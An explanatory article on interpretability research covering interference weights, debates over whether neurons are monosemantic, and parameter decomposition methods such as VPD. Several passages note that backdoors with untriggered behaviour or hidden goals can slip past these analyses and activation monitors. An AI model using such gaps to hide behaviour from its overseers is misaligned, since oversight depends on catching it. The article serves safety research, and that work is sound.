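In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic found a weight like this in a trained transformer and measured the harm it did. The model has one layer, 256 entries in its residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. After training it on English text and code, the team fitted a transcoder with 4,096 units to its MLP layer. They then multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, transcoder units and output scores, which produced about 331 million virtual weights, one for each pair of endpoints. Of these, 21 million connect tokens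 and positions directly to output scores.

The model had learned to complete ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Its three main paths each gave the highest score to a different token: " Mrs" for the direct path from the input, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP layer. The model predicted "E" because all three paths also scored it fairly high.

The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" was to the output token "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training set, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. An analyst who saw only the table of weights might look for a subtle rule of English the model had learned.

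### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give every virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight that leads to an output token, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, w^2 \;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p(1-p)\right],$$

where $w$ is the virtual weight, $s$ is the activation of its source, $p$ is the probability the model gives the target token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model gives the token a 50% chance, and about 0.0001 when it gives it a 0.01% chance. The same weight is therefore 2,500 times more effective in the first case. A large weight can be almost ineffective if other paths have already ruled out its target.

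A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the team removes it. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a weight with positive helpfulness improves predictions on average. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the score of a token that the model gives a 20% chance. Removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.865 if that token comes next and lowers it by about 0.135 if another token does. The weight is helpful on average if its token comes next more than 13.5% of the time in such cases. The token "utions" follows "IN" 0% of the time, so that weight is harmful.

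The team measured effectiveness for all the virtual weights on about 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness takes much more computation to measure, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. They estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens.

For "IN", sorting by effectiveness worked much better than sorting by size. The weight to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the best weights from "IN", and "E" rose to second place behind "T". The other top tokens were plausible endings in capital letters.

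A unit's largest weights are sometimes helpful. For example, one transcoder unit responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights point to the East Asian full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters. But the largest weights of a unit for French word endings point to Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights stayed mixed in with helpful ones.

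Almost all of the most effective weights in the model were helpful. In each family of paths, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training corrects a weight much more strongly if it often spoils predictions than if it rarely affects the output.

### Tens of millions of useful connections

If most virtual weights were interference, an analyst could delete them and read what was left. Turner and colleagues tried this by removing the least effective weights first:

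| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

A nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average, so removing 70% of the weights does very little damage. But even for a model with one layer, the remaining 30% is nearly 100 million numbers. When the team kept only 1%, close to the original number of parameters, the model became much worse.

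A more accurate score probably wouldn't solve the problem. In the random sample, 47.6% of weights had positive average helpfulness, and tens of percent were clearly above zero. If these weights improve the predictions, they can't all be interference.

The result is less discouraging if we keep only the most helpful weights. The team estimates that 2.4% of the virtual weights, about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% provide 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many together could do more damage.

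Turner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better basis, meaning a better set of units to measure connections between. The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose a model has learned that any of 1,000 word endings can come before any of 1,000 word beginnings. Connecting the individual tokens directly takes a million weights, but using one unit for "word ending" and another for "word beginning" reduces that to 2,001. Their transcoder also had several polysemantic units, and they suspect that the model's attention heads each do several jobs. Parameter decomposition, which splits the matrices themselves, is another way to search for better units, although products of its pieces can also contain interference.

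Both scores depend on the text used to compute them. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in that text, the connections that carry out the hidden behaviour will look ineffective and an analyst will prune them. Computing either score for every connection in a frontier model is not yet practical. Checking whether two connected features are ever active together takes less compute and gives a clue to whether the connection has any effect. Anthropic found that many virtual weights in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

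### The neuron that detected cats and cars

In the experiment on interference weights, the team used a transcoder because they assumed that neurons are too polysemantic to study directly. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 15, 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that this assumption is largely wrong. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and helped write *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that popularised the idea of polysemantic neurons.

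That essay's best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it responds to fox faces but not dobermann faces.

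These extra cases are better evidence than the label alone, because someone who thought of the neuron as a cat-and-car detector would not have expected a pool table. On October 30 Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. If this is right, a weight from this neuron to a later car detector is easy to interpret. It means a V shape in the right place is evidence for a car.

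*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah, who found the circuit, interpreted it at the time as superposition. Cammarata says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, which he blames partly on weak tools and partly on the network's design. After he changed the design but kept the size and training data the same, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but he didn't find neurons that responded to unrelated things.

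### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that first detects one thing comes to detect related things too. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

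On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another example from the essay. A neuron in a frontier model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to encoded web addresses. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

The difference between branching and superposition matters when reading weights. Superposition puts features together because they rarely occur at the same time, so knowing one meaning of a neuron doesn't help an analyst guess the others. If neurons branch instead, the known meaning does help, and a strong connection to a seemingly unrelated neuron may be worth investigating.

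Neurons in many recent models can have negative as well as positive activations, and the two signs, called poles, can do different things. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

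Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on judgement, especially about weak activations. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which someone could count as one job or several. He offers the overall figure as a rough guide and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which one language model wrote explanations of the neurons in another. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. This figure and the 90% in the new essay measure different things, though many people compare them. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, with weaker tools and a different standard. The new figure is also higher because it counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, so a neuron with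 two unrelated functions, one for each sign, counts as two clean poles.

A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that, with modern AI tools, Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. That is still a very large increase, and differences between models can't explain it. But the tools improved and the standard also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from each. To separate the two effects, someone would need to apply both standards to the same explanations.

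Nearly all of this evidence comes from activations, because researchers work out what a neuron does from the inputs that activate it. The essay is still relevant to weight-based analysis because, when a neuron has one clear function, researchers can interpret the row and column of weights attached to it.

Interference weights would remain even if every neuron were clean. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write into a residual stream with only 1,600 entries. At most 1,600 directions can be mutually perpendicular there, so the neurons' directions must overlap. Some virtual weights between understandable neurons will therefore exist only because of that overlap. The experiment with "IN" and "utions" found interference even between plain tokens, whose meanings aren't in dispute.

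### Further evidence about neurons

Other researchers had begun returning to neurons before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. When a question required the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons carried out individual steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

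Goodfire published a more systematic study in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks as the model ran raised its loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single kind of job or one that mattered far more than the others, though the team accepts that some are genuinely polysemantic.

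They then used AI agents to describe neurons and tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a passage would activate a neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description can rule out most random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These tests are much better evidence that a description is accurate than a person's opinion that a list of examples has a theme.

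Tigges and colleagues kept roughly 8% of neurons, but that result may not hold for other kinds of model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss to at most 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but both figures are well above 8%. The total number of neurons rose about twentyfold between those two models, so a full account of one prediction becomes longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easier to describe.

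Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them. A neuron always writes along one direction, given by its column in the MLP's output matrix. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" for seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and the author of the fourth Gospel (John). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

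*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

### What the critics dispute

The essay caused great excitement at first. In the reactions Mowshowitz collected, an OpenAI employee predicted that people may remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were mostly calmer. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples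 still look polysemantic.

A loose enough description can connect almost any set of examples. One neuron's description in the essay is a feeling of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. That might be what the neuron detects, or it might be an ingenious summary of a mixed list. Cammarata replies that the number of meanings matters less than the reason they share a neuron. Goodfire's prediction tests are a stronger answer, because an ingenious summary of old examples should fail on new ones. But those tests work best for strong activations, so they provide less evidence about the weak ones, which people disagree about most often.

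Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately absurd example in which a neuron for pointed objects helps carry out a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. Separate descriptions of the two neurons wouldn't reveal this. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more larger groups. Weights can narrow the search by showing which later neurons take input from both, but interference makes many of those connections misleading.

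*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports harsher criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. This can be true even if 90% of neuron poles have a clear job, because researchers can know that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* without knowing how the model uses it, together with thousands of others, to write an essay about shipwrecks.

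Cammarata accepts that some people have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also argues that understanding builds on itself, because each neuron researchers identify limits what its neighbours could be doing. That is plausible, since researchers read the circuits of InceptionV1 this way, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a whole language model.

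Another objection is that descriptions tested on ordinary text may fail in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but points out that an original purpose of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations. A neuron could have an obvious everyday function and a second one that no ordinary text reveals.

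The evidence supports part of Cammarata's case. Neurons in current language models seem much easier to describe than most researchers believed in 2023, and analysts can reasonably try studying them before training a substitute for them. The evidence that superposition is mostly a mistake is much weaker. Much of it comes from image networks and strong activations, and it doesn't account for the interference that Turner and colleagues measured.

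### Anthropic lowers its ambitions

Some leading researchers had long doubted that anyone could explain a whole network. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful but cautious response to Cammarata, quotes Olah's suggestion that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the Google DeepMind team moved towards tasks that address safety problems in today's models, where researchers can check their work by experiment.

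Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change on December 3, 2026, less than two months after Cammarata's essay. Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would shift from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text was progressing well. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

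The decision reflects how soon the team thinks it needs results and doesn't prove that a full account is impossible. But the team has access to a frontier model's weights and years of experience studying them, so it matters that it expects more from activations in the near term. A monitor that translates activations can warn people about what a model is doing now, but not about behaviour that no input has yet triggered.

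## Can a weight matrix be split into parts that each do one job?

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weight matrices into parts. It relies on the idea that, for any one input, the network uses only a small share of what it has learned. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model whose weights encode both that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue. The model doesn't need the fact about Paris to process a prompt about the sky. If we could write the weights as a sum of simple parts, the model might need only a few of them for each input, and we could study those few on their own.

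Unlike SVD, which ranks its pieces by strength, parameter decomposition chooses parts by their effect on the network's output. Take the earlier example of French, code and poetry, three features that share two dimensions. This matrix sends each feature to its own neuron:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has only two columns, so its rank is 2 and SVD splits it into two pieces. The pieces have equal singular values, so SVD doesn't determine a unique pair of directions. A more useful split has three rank-one parts, one for each row. On French text, only the French part affects the output. The three neurons receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0, 0. Removing the code part, the poetry part or both leaves this result unchanged, but removing the French part changes it to 0, 0, 0.

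### Three methods in sixteen months

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. Each of its parts was a complete set of weights for the whole network. For every input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. It then kept a fixed number of the parts with the highest estimates and trained them to reproduce the output without the others. It also trained all the parts to add up to the original weights and penalised complicated parts.

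*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three faults in this method. Storing 100 parts took 100 times as much memory as storing the network. The user had to guess how many parts an input needs, and the method found the right answer only within a narrow range of settings. It also relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what a network's output depends on.

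Their own method, from June 2025, addressed all three. It splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, which take little space. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it can be stored as 3,840 numbers. Small networks learn to predict which pieces are needed for each input, so nobody has to choose in advance how many to use. The method also removes random amounts of the pieces and checks whether the output changes, rather than estimating each piece's importance from gradients.

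Bushnaq and colleagues tested this only on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including two that had been too hard for the earlier method. When they moved to language models, random removal was too weak a test. It rarely removes the most damaging combination of pieces, so a decomposition could do well on average and still fail badly on that combination.

The third method, adversarial parameter decomposition, dates from May 2026 and is abbreviated VPD because APD already referred to the first method. VPD adds a search for the most damaging combination and a penalty on pieces that do several jobs.

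### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a parameter subcomponent, which reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, as in the example with three features, so the method can separate features in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't account for, and including it makes the sum exact.

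A second network predicts the causal importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent at every position in a text. An importance of 0 means that fully or partly removing the subcomponent should not change the output, and an importance of 1 means that the subcomponent must be kept. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

To test these predictions, VPD runs the original model with altered weights. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask,

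$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c , \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 .$$

The mask can take any value from the importance up to 1, depending on $r_c$. An importance of 0 allows any mask from 0 to 1, an importance of 0.3 allows any from 0.3 to 1, and an importance of 1 fixes the mask at 1 whatever $r_c$ is. The output should stay the same for every allowed choice of masks. VPD can't check every choice, so it samples some at random and uses an optimiser to search for harmful ones.

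Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictor together to reduce a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when $r_c$ is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when the optimiser chooses $r_c$ to do the most damage |
| Importance minimality | High importance values |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many positions |
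| Remainder size | Large entries in $\Delta$ |

The first two measure changes in the output by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The importance penalty keeps the predictor from marking everything as important, which the first two alone would allow because nothing could then be removed.

The frequency penalty deals with a less obvious problem. A single rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs, for example one when the input points along its read direction and another when it points the opposite way. Splitting it in two doesn't reduce the importance penalty, because each job still needs a subcomponent whenever it comes up. The frequency penalty therefore charges a subcomponent roughly

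$$s \log_2(1+s),$$

where $s$ is the number of positions in a batch at which it is important. One subcomponent that is important at 8 positions costs 25.4, but two that are important at 4 positions each cost 18.6 together, so splitting now pays. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error and don't claim that it is the best choice.

### Why every combination must be removable

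Suppose that on a text about cooking, subcomponent A adds 5 to the score of "Norway" and subcomponent B subtracts 5. Their effects cancel, so removing both changes nothing, and a test that removes all the unneeded subcomponents at once would count both as unneeded. But both affect the computation, since removing only A lowers the score by 5 and removing only B raises it by 5. VPD's masks can remove one and keep the other, so training pushes the predictor to mark both as important.

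Without this rule, a decomposition could pass every other test and explain nothing. For each text in the training data, we could invent a part that produces exactly the right output for that text and declare it the only part needed. We could then add one more part, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, so that the parts add up to the original weights. This decomposition would reproduce the model perfectly with one part per text, but it would be a lookup table that we could have written without examining the network. VPD's rule excludes it because switching on some of the other invented parts would ruin the output.

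The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's behaviour on one text and another set explains its behaviour on a second, a model containing both sets should still work on both texts. Researchers could then, in principle, build an account of the whole network from many small ones.

However, a strict version of the rule would reject good decompositions. For example, 100 circuits that the model doesn't use on a text might each add noise of 0.1 or −0.1 to some score. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a total of around 1. An optimiser that removes all the negative circuits and keeps about 50 positive ones can push the total to 5. To limit this, the team's main test applies the same choice of $r_c$ to a whole batch of texts, so the optimiser has to find flaws that many texts share. The team doesn't have a firm answer to how much robustness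 is enough.

### What VPD found in a small language model

Four of the eight authors work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so benefits if the method looks promising. The code and the trained decomposition are public, so others can check the results.

The team trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on a large public collection of text. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices but left out the embedding, which holds more than half of the parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, 9,972 ended up in use. On average, about 205 were important at each position, or 2.1% of those in use.

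The next table shows how well the model predicts text when the team leaves out the remainder and masks the subcomponents in different ways:

| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
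| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column compares each version with the original model at an earlier stage of its training. A figure of 11.8% means the masked model predicts text only as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training. This measure is demanding because most of the improvement comes early in training. The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means the model gives the correct token about 20% less probability on average.

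A model with about 2% of the subcomponents switched on at each position still writes recognisable text. But removing the other subcomponents raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94. Each of these matters little, but together they hold a good deal of what the model learned late in training.

The adversarial tests are more worrying. In these tests, the optimiser can alter only what the predictor has marked as at least partly removable:

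| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all 24 matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67, so a long enough search finds a combination of subcomponents that does more than half as much damage as deleting the matrices. Some of that damage may come from exploiting harmless noise, but Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition is less robust than they want. An analyst who removes a few subcomponents for ordinary reasons is unlikely to hit on such a combination by accident, but the decomposition does not guarantee that the supposedly unneeded subcomponents are unneeded.

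Most of the subcomponents the team describe have a recognisable theme, such as opening brackets or words about time. To check this more systematically, they showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders once the team ignored importance values below 0.1.

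### Attention that several heads share

Attention has been difficult for activation-based methods, partly because several heads can share one computation. VPD splits the query and key matrices of a whole layer at once, so a subcomponent can extend across heads. The query-key product of head $h$ then becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h = \sum_{c,\,c'} v_c \left(u_c^{h} \cdot u_{c'}^{h}\right) v_{c'}^\top ,$$

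where $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. The number in brackets depends only on the weights and gives the strength of the link between the two. Because this model rotates its queries and keys, the strength of a link also varies with the distance between the two tokens.

The second layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs. In one pair, both subcomponents are important at nearly every position, and their link is strongest at short distances. This suggests that the pair makes the model attend to the previous few tokens. The link appears in several heads, although researchers would normally attribute this behaviour to the one head that does it most. When the team removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been high. Removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable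 effect.

This is good evidence that the heads share one mechanism for selecting which tokens to attend to. It's less clear why they share it. The heads seem to read mostly different information from those tokens, so together they may carry more than a single head could, but the measured differences are small.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and brackets. This pair makes the heads attend to recent boundaries in the text. Some heads attend only a few tokens back, and others much further. The model could use this to keep track of lists or open brackets.

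Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It's strongly active on most of them but usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", because it works with two key subcomponents that respond to those words. Anyone who looked only at its activation would overestimate how often it matters. The detector is also crude and sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

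### Six subcomponents or 150?

The team also traced how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 58.6%. They first looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction with everything else removed, and found that six were enough. Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to the next position, and two detect the verb "lost" and promote pronouns.

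The six subcomponents can produce the answer on their own, but they are not a complete explanation, because many others normally suppress competing answers. With only the six switched on, "her" gets a probability of 89.5%, higher than in the full model. When the optimiser could also switch on the other subcomponents in harmful combinations, the probability fell below 0.05%. A search that took these combinations into account kept 150 subcomponents, and "her" still got 44.3% under the same kind of attack.

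The same procedure for "The prince lost" kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the first set at the same positions. Six subcomponents were again enough to produce "his". When the team ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model also predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to the male pronoun.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that many published circuits probably have the same flaw, because researchers often find them by removing everything else at once. The warning is fair, but it also counts against their own method. If a four-layer model needs at least 150 subcomponents to predict one pronoun, a full explanation of even a short sentence will be long. They didn't try to understand all 150, and they note that their diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, but not the rule that connects them.

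### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

If a subcomponent really does one job, changing it should change only that job. The team found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and mostly ignore the same character elsewhere. They changed one of them by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in ":o". In symbols, the edit was

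$$W' = W - u v^\top - \alpha\, \hat{o}\, v^\top ,$$

where $\hat o$ is the direction that raises the score of "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The second term removes the old subcomponent and the third puts in one with the same read direction and a new write direction. The minus sign before $\alpha$ is there because this subcomponent's reading happens to be negative on emoticons.

The edit worked without any training. The team compared its side effects with those of LoRA adapters trained for the same purpose and penalised for changing other predictions. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

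So far, ordinary fine-tuning works better if there are enough examples. The comparison slightly understates VPD's usefulness, because the team used the subcomponent to find the adapters' training examples. But they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them, and they describe the example as cherry-picked. Goodfire's summary is less cautious and presents the edit as proof that VPD finds real mechanisms inside models. One favourable case is not enough to establish that in general.

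### The same number of parts, but not the same parts

Feature splitting is a common problem with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A version with more units often has several narrow units where a smaller version had one broad unit. A unit for punctuation, for example, might become separate units for punctuation in code, recipes and legal documents. This makes it hard to tell whether the units reflect the network or just the size of the tool.

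VPD should resist splitting one mechanism into many narrow versions because its random masks partly switch unneeded subcomponents back on. If it split a mechanism into 50 versions and marked only one as important at a time, the masks would partly activate the other 49 and make the output far too large.

The team tested this by giving VPD between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents. It used about 6,500 to 7,000 each time, counted with a different cut-off from the one that gave 9,972. Transcoders used nearly all their units, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of units had more than one close match in the larger one, a sign of splitting. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

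The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because subcomponents from different VPD runs tend not to match closely. The team repeated the decomposition from different random starts, found the closest match for each subcomponent, and averaged the similarities, where 1 means identical directions. The average was 0.52 for read directions, 0.48 for write directions and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. That is far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents, but per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, reached 0.44 or less.

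Different runs of VPD therefore find a similar number of parts, but not the same set. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case agreement between runs is the wrong test. That's possible, but then an analyst can't treat the parts from one run as the definitive list of the network's mechanisms. A finding about a particular subcomponent would be more convincing if it also appeared in a second run.

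### How it compares with transcoders

The team replaced all four MLP layers with their reconstructions and measured how much the loss rose. For a given number of active units, the loss rose less with VPD than with either per-layer transcoders or cross-layer ones, whose units can write to several layers. This held for three ways of counting units. But the test favoured VPD because it had been trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to imitate each layer's activations.

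When the team trained the transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's advantage disappeared. In one setting, the best comparable per-layer transcoder raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

VPD was still much steadier when conditions changed. A transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier replacements. Per-layer transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations with errors, while VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. The transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors, which improves their score but makes them a worse guide to the original layers. VPD can't do this as easily because its parts come from the original matrices and run through the original neurons.

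### Will it work on large models?

Some remaining problems are with the method itself. The importance predictor mostly rates subcomponents as either important or unimportant, though some matter a little. A mechanism can also involve several matrices, so VPD needs a further step to group subcomponents. The current step groups only subcomponents that are important at the same position, so it can miss a mechanism that connects two positions, such as an induction head. Some subcomponents also still seem to do several jobs, such as one in the princess example that responds to both female names and scientific text.

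A deeper problem is that nobody has a general measure of how simple a part is. VPD favours parts that have rank one and matter for few inputs, but such parts could still interact in complicated ways in the neurons. The team's early measurements suggest these interactions may be fairly simple, though the team calls the evidence far from conclusive.

VPD might also be a poor fit for the behaviour that safety researchers care about most. It favours parts that few positions need, whereas a tendency to pursue a hidden goal might affect a large share of what a model writes. This doesn't rule VPD out, because it did find subcomponents that are important at nearly every position. Like the effectiveness scores for virtual weights, VPD can also miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the text it is run on, because none of the five losses then favours separating the responsible weights into their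 own part.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The importance predictor is an eight-layer transformer. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens of text. By a common rule of thumb, training the predictor alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. The team suggests that decomposing a model only for a narrow kind of text could reduce the computation, but hasn't tried it.

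The October 2026 version of Bushnaq and colleagues' paper still describes the same 67-million-parameter model. The best evidence on larger models comes from a paper on a rival method, *Weights Read and Write Features*, which reports that VPD often learned dense components that would be hard to interpret and performed poorly on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. VPD's interpretability score fell from 0.37 on GPT-2 to 0.22 on Qwen3-8B, and adding a penalty to make the components sparser didn't help.

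The result doesn't rule out VPD at that scale, because researchers proposing a competitor have less reason to get the best out of it, and the method needs a lot of tuning for each new model. The result does show that applying VPD to a model with billions of parameters is not yet routine, and the largest models have hundreds of times as many.

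## Can networks be trained so that their weights are readable?

The methods described so far, including parameter decomposition, analyze a trained network as it is. Researchers can also change the network to make its weights easier to read. One approach sets nearly all the weights to zero, which leaves few connections to explain. Another removes the nonlinear rule from the MLP layers, so that ordinary matrix algebra describes them exactly.

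### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers to write Python code. In the sparsest ones, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The matrices started dense. After each update, the team kept the largest entries in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the share they kept over the first half of training. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. The team also limited activations so that no more than about a quarter were nonzero.

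A neuron that reads a residual stream of 2,048 entries normally has 2,048 incoming weights. In a very sparse model it may have fewer than ten, so it can't easily combine weak signals from many concepts.

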